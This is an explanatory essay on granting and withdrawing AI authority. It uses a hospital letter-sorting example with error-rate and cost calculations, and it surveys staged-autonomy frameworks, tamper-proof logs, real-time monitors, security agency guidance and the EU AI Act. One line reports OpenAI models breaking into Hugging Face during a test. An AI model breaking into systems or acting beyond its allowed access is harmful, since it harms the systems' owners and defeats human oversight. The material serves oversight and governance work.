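Suppose hospital staff sort letters from family doctors into urgent and routine, and make the serious error of putting an urgent patient in the routine queue with 10 letters in 1,000. An AI system has sorted 300 randomly chosen old letters without making this error. By the 3/n rule, its error rate could still be as high as 10 in 1,000, so the trials do not yet show that it is better than the staff. The staff's rate is also uncertain. If it comes from an audit that found 10 errors in 1,000 letters, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 18 in 1,000.

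The table adds invented but plausible costs per letter. It uses the AI's highest plausible error rate and assumes that a human checker catches 60% of the AI's errors.

| | Staff alone | AI alone | AI with a person checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Loss from errors, at £2,000 each | £20 | £20 | £8 |
| Delay | £3 | £0 | £3 |
| Work | £4 | £1 | £5 |
| **Total** | **£27** | **£21** | **£16** |
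| Total if an AI error costs £5,000 | £27 | £51 | £28 |

If all errors cost the same, the hospital should use the AI with a checker. But most staff errors involve borderline letters, while an AI may occasionally misread a letter that any nurse would recognise as an emergency. If this raises the average cost of the AI's errors to £5,000, using staff alone narrowly becomes the cheapest option. And if the checker tends to misread the same letters as the AI, and so catches only 30% of its errors, the checked AI costs £43 per letter.

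The hospital can use these costs to work out how much evidence it needs. At £5,000 per error, the AI alone beats the staff if it makes fewer than 5.2 errors per 1,000 letters, and confirming that would take about 580 letters without an error. With a checker who catches 60% of errors, the AI has to make fewer than 9.5 per 1,000, and about 320 letters without an error are enough to confirm it.

The hospital could use the expected error rate instead of the highest plausible one. For an assessor who considered every error rate equally likely before the test, the expected rate after 300 clean trials is only one in 302. At that rate, the AI alone would cost about £18 per letter even with the more expensive errors, so somebody who cared only about the average outcome would hand over the work now. The highest plausible rate makes more sense when patients bear the risk and the hospital could not easily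 take the work back.

So far the calculation treats errors as separate events. Suppose the hospital receives 100,000 letters a year, of which staff missort 1,000. The AI normally missorts only 200, but one year in five a bad update makes it missort another 5,000 before anybody notices. It averages 1,200 errors a year (200 + 0.2 × 5,000), more than the staff make, and testing before the update could not have revealed the problem. If regular audits caught the fault after 500 missorted letters, the average would fall to 300. In this example, the audits reduce errors more than any likely improvement in the AI's ordinary error rate would.

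### Raising authority in stages

The hospital needs less evidence of reliability to use an AI with a checker than to use an AI alone, so it can start by giving the AI little authority and use that period to collect the evidence needed to justify giving it more.

| Stage | What the AI does | Evidence the hospital needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Sorts every letter, but nobody acts on the result | Good results on old letters with known answers |
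| Advice | Suggests a queue to the person reading the letter | An error rate in parallel running that is no worse than the staff's |
| Approval of each act | Prepares the booking for a person to confirm | Checkers who have time to read the letters and catch most planted errors |
| Reversible acts alone | Sorts letters itself, and staff can move them back | An error rate below the break-even point, audits of letters that nobody else reads, and a successful drill in undoing its work |

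Running the AI in parallel with staff takes little extra work because the staff's decisions provide a comparison. Experts have to settle the disagreements, and they should also check a sample of letters where the AI and the staff agree, since both may be wrong.

Evidence of whether an AI was right often becomes harder to collect once it acts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can make a driverless car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, that does not show that braking was necessary. Similarly, after an agent disconnects a computer to contain an attack, nobody can observe whether the attack would have spread. The paper also shows that records which do not separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor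 tries to use them cautiously.

The hospital can give the AI more authority over some decisions than others. Moving a letter to the urgent queue does little harm if it is a mistake, so the hospital could let the AI do that alone long before letting it send letters to the routine queue. Similarly, a security team could let an agent escalate alerts before letting it close them. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes granting autonomy separately for each skill. Each promotion would require evidence and a recorded decision by a person, and an agent could never promote itself.

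*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, recommends at least three, five and eight work cycles before successive promotions. But the number of cases matters more than the number of cycles. If each cycle has 50 cases, eight cycles without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 0.75%.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair faults in a major cloud provider's network and gain authority in stages. They start by suggesting repairs and progress to making them alone for approved kinds of fault. To advance, they must spend a minimum period meeting thresholds on five measures, including how often they take unnecessary action and how often people overrule them. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults by itself, in minutes instead of hours.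 Malik also reports unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers.

These figures come from an insider, and Malik gives neither the thresholds nor the number of incidents, so readers cannot work out how high the rate of serious failures might still be. The approach also suits networks unusually well, because software can test whether a router works after a repair, whereas the hospital has no such test for whether a letter was urgent.

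### Lowering it again

An AI should lose authority faster than it gains it. Under *HAIF*, any member of the team can lower an AI's authority without formal approval, and a critical error lowers it immediately. If an agent in Malik's system fails too often on one category of fault, it automatically loses authority over that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can be returned to giving advice.

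A model update should also trigger a review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that updates, retraining and new tools can invalidate earlier evidence. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for programming agents, would automatically demote an agent if an upgrade worsened its results on replayed tests. The hospital could do the same by testing each new version on a private set of letters with known answers. To catch changes the supplier makes without notice, it could also run 50 of these letters every day. Each run would have a 99% chance of revealing a fault that affects one letter in ten, but only a 5% chance of revealing one that affects one in 1,000.

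A model's surroundings can change while the model stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless car that stays in one city but moves from summer into winter, with more rain and darkness. Its method lets an assessor reuse some earlier evidence by assuming that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old. At the hospital, a new letter template or a flu epidemic could make that assumption false.

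After a serious error, the hospital should return that kind of letter to human approval until it understands the cause, which requires having people available to do it. *HAIF* also calls for lowering the AI's authority when a team has too few checkers, but such a team probably also has too few people to do the work without the AI. An institution that has not kept enough staff to take over from the AI may therefore be unable to lower its authority when necessary.

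### Safeguards and what they leave open

Every safeguard reduces some kinds of harm and leaves others uncovered.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit what the agent can damage | Wrong choices within the permissions |
| Separate backups | Restore lost data | Leaked data, harm during the outage, and false records copied into the backup |
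| A way to stop and reverse | Shortens the damage | Acts that nobody notices in time or that nobody can undo |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | Show what happened | Failures that nobody looks for |
| An independent second source | Exposes errors in the first | Errors that both sources share |
| Exercises without the AI | Keep skills and reveal missing staff | Outages longer or busier than the exercise |
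| Incident reporting | Warns others about known failures | Failures that nobody recognises |

Logs need to be protected from the agent. In their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise running agents in an environment where they cannot write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log before it is carried out. The agencies also acknowledge that agents can produce enormous, repetitive logs and act faster than people can monitor them, and that some of the tools may operate outside the monitored system. A complete log may therefore help an investigator but do little to stop an agent in time.

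Automatic monitoring can stop an agent sooner. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends basing the amount of monitoring on the stakes of the agent's actions, how easily people can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor overwhelms people with alarms or misses serious failures.

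Partnership on AI gives summarising content as an example of a low-stakes action. That is true of summarising a newsletter but not an asylum interview, so an institution has to judge the stakes by the decision the output will be used to make.

Safeguards can also fail together. If one administrator's account controls the agent's permissions, the logs and the backups, an attacker who steals that account defeats all three. Exercises should test for shared weaknesses like this, and they should resemble a real failure. If staff sort 50 letters by hand on a quiet afternoon, the hospital learns little about whether they could sort 400 a day for a week.

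### What official advice recommends

The May guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading excludes agents that handle medical records, asylum files or security alerts. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) calls the guidance the first on AI agents from the security agencies of these five allied countries.

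However, the agencies recommend raising an agent's autonomy gradually and evaluating the agent continuously to decide when to expand or withdraw that autonomy. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The restriction thus appears temporary, but the agencies do not specify what evidence would end it. They also suggest the option of no longer doing low-value repetitive work, which the comparison between AI and people leaves out. A security team might benefit more from switching off a useless detection rule than from having an agent close its alerts.

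On 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued further advice. It warned about the risks of such agents but also said they could be a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders, and it encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for security. It advised them to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expand autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature.

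The July advice is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the May guidance, because almost any agent that helps defend a network has to read sensitive data. One way to combine them is to start with an agent that investigates and recommends actions but cannot close alerts or disconnect machines, and that sees only the logs it needs. The agencies do not explicitly recommend this compromise.

### What the law requires

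All of this advice is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on "high-risk" systems, including technical safeguards and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The National Law Review lists law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses and medical devices among the products. Under the amending regulation the EU has adopted, a supplier that considers its system exempt because it poses no significant risk will still have to document why.

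Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on certain practices, rules on staff AI literacy and duties for suppliers of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that transparency duties generally took effect on 2 August 2026. None of these requires a hospital to show that its AI rarely makes mistakes. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

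The United States has no comparable law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious proposals on advanced AI, none of which has passed. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which could cover cases like the false police tip. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

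These bills focus on companies that develop advanced models. The American rules already in force for institutions that use AI apply to federal agencies. For high-impact uses, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to introduce testing before deployment, monitoring, fail-safes and a way to appeal, or stop using the AI.

After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixed response. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own list showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Energy moved two uses out of the high-impact class, which exempted them from the rules. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security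 had not published updated lists.

So a binding deadline made some agencies act, though completed entries do not show how well they tested anything. There is less evidence from companies. Crowell & Moring cite a figure from research firm Gartner that only 13% of organisations believe they have adequate governance for AI agents. Nobody appears to have measured how many follow the May guidance.

### The case against waiting

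While an institution waits for better evidence, people keep making the errors they make now. If the AI in the hospital example really missorts 2 letters in 1,000, every year of waiting results in 800 avoidable errors. The patients affected will probably never learn that the AI would have sorted their letters correctly, whereas an error by the AI could make the news. An institution that fears blame therefore has a reason to wait longer than is good for its patients.

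The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. If Americans could buy driverless cars in 2020 that were 10% safer than the average human driver, and experience on the road helped make them about 90% safer by 2035, the cars would save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, the cars would save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves examined.

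The calculation starts with cars that are already safer than people, but RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached that point. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) would allow a car on the road if its *expected* safety was acceptable, even though its actual safety might be worse, as long as feedback from use quickly reduced the uncertainty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues against basing safety decisions on an improving trend, because changes to the car and new road conditions can alter how often it fails.

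By using an AI, an institution learns things it can't learn from tests, such as which letters the AI misreads and how staff respond to its suggestions. But it learns them only if somebody discovers the errors, and an error that causes a car crash is far more likely to be discovered than a wrongly closed alert. Running the AI in parallel with the existing process provides much of the same experience without exposing anyone to the AI's mistakes, though it cannot show how people behave once they rely on the system.

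In security, waiting for much stronger evidence that AI is reliable also lets attackers benefit from it first. Attackers do not wait, and they can use unreliable AI far more easily than defenders can. An attacker whose agent fails 99 times in 100 may still get in on the hundredth attempt, but a defender cannot use an agent that misses 99 attacks in 100.

Waiting for one particular test is easier to justify than waiting for certainty. If the AI missorts 2 letters in 1,000, a month's delay leads to about 67 avoidable errors at the hospital. If it actually missorts 20 in 1,000, using it during that month would add about 83 errors. It is therefore reasonable to spend a month running the AI alongside the existing process to find out which is true. If the present AI is already good, waiting three years for a much better one would lead to 2,400 avoidable errors.

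The case for starting now is strongest where nobody currently does the work and the AI adds to existing protection. At the supercomputing centre that gets up to 134,000 alerts a day, an agent can find attacks by looking through alerts no analyst would ever open, provided that the centre keeps its other checks. The same is true of smoke detection and early warnings of generator faults. The case is also fairly strong for letting an agent disconnect laptops at night when no analyst is on duty.

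The case for relying on AI early is weaker where people already do the work tolerably well and errors are hard to see. If the Home Office had waited to use its summarising tool, the known disadvantage would have been about 23 extra minutes per case. That adds up to long delays for applicants in a backlog, but the department could also have shortened the delays by hiring more staff. The case is weakest for missile warning and the release of weapons, where operators have too few real attacks to learn from and cannot undo a mistake.
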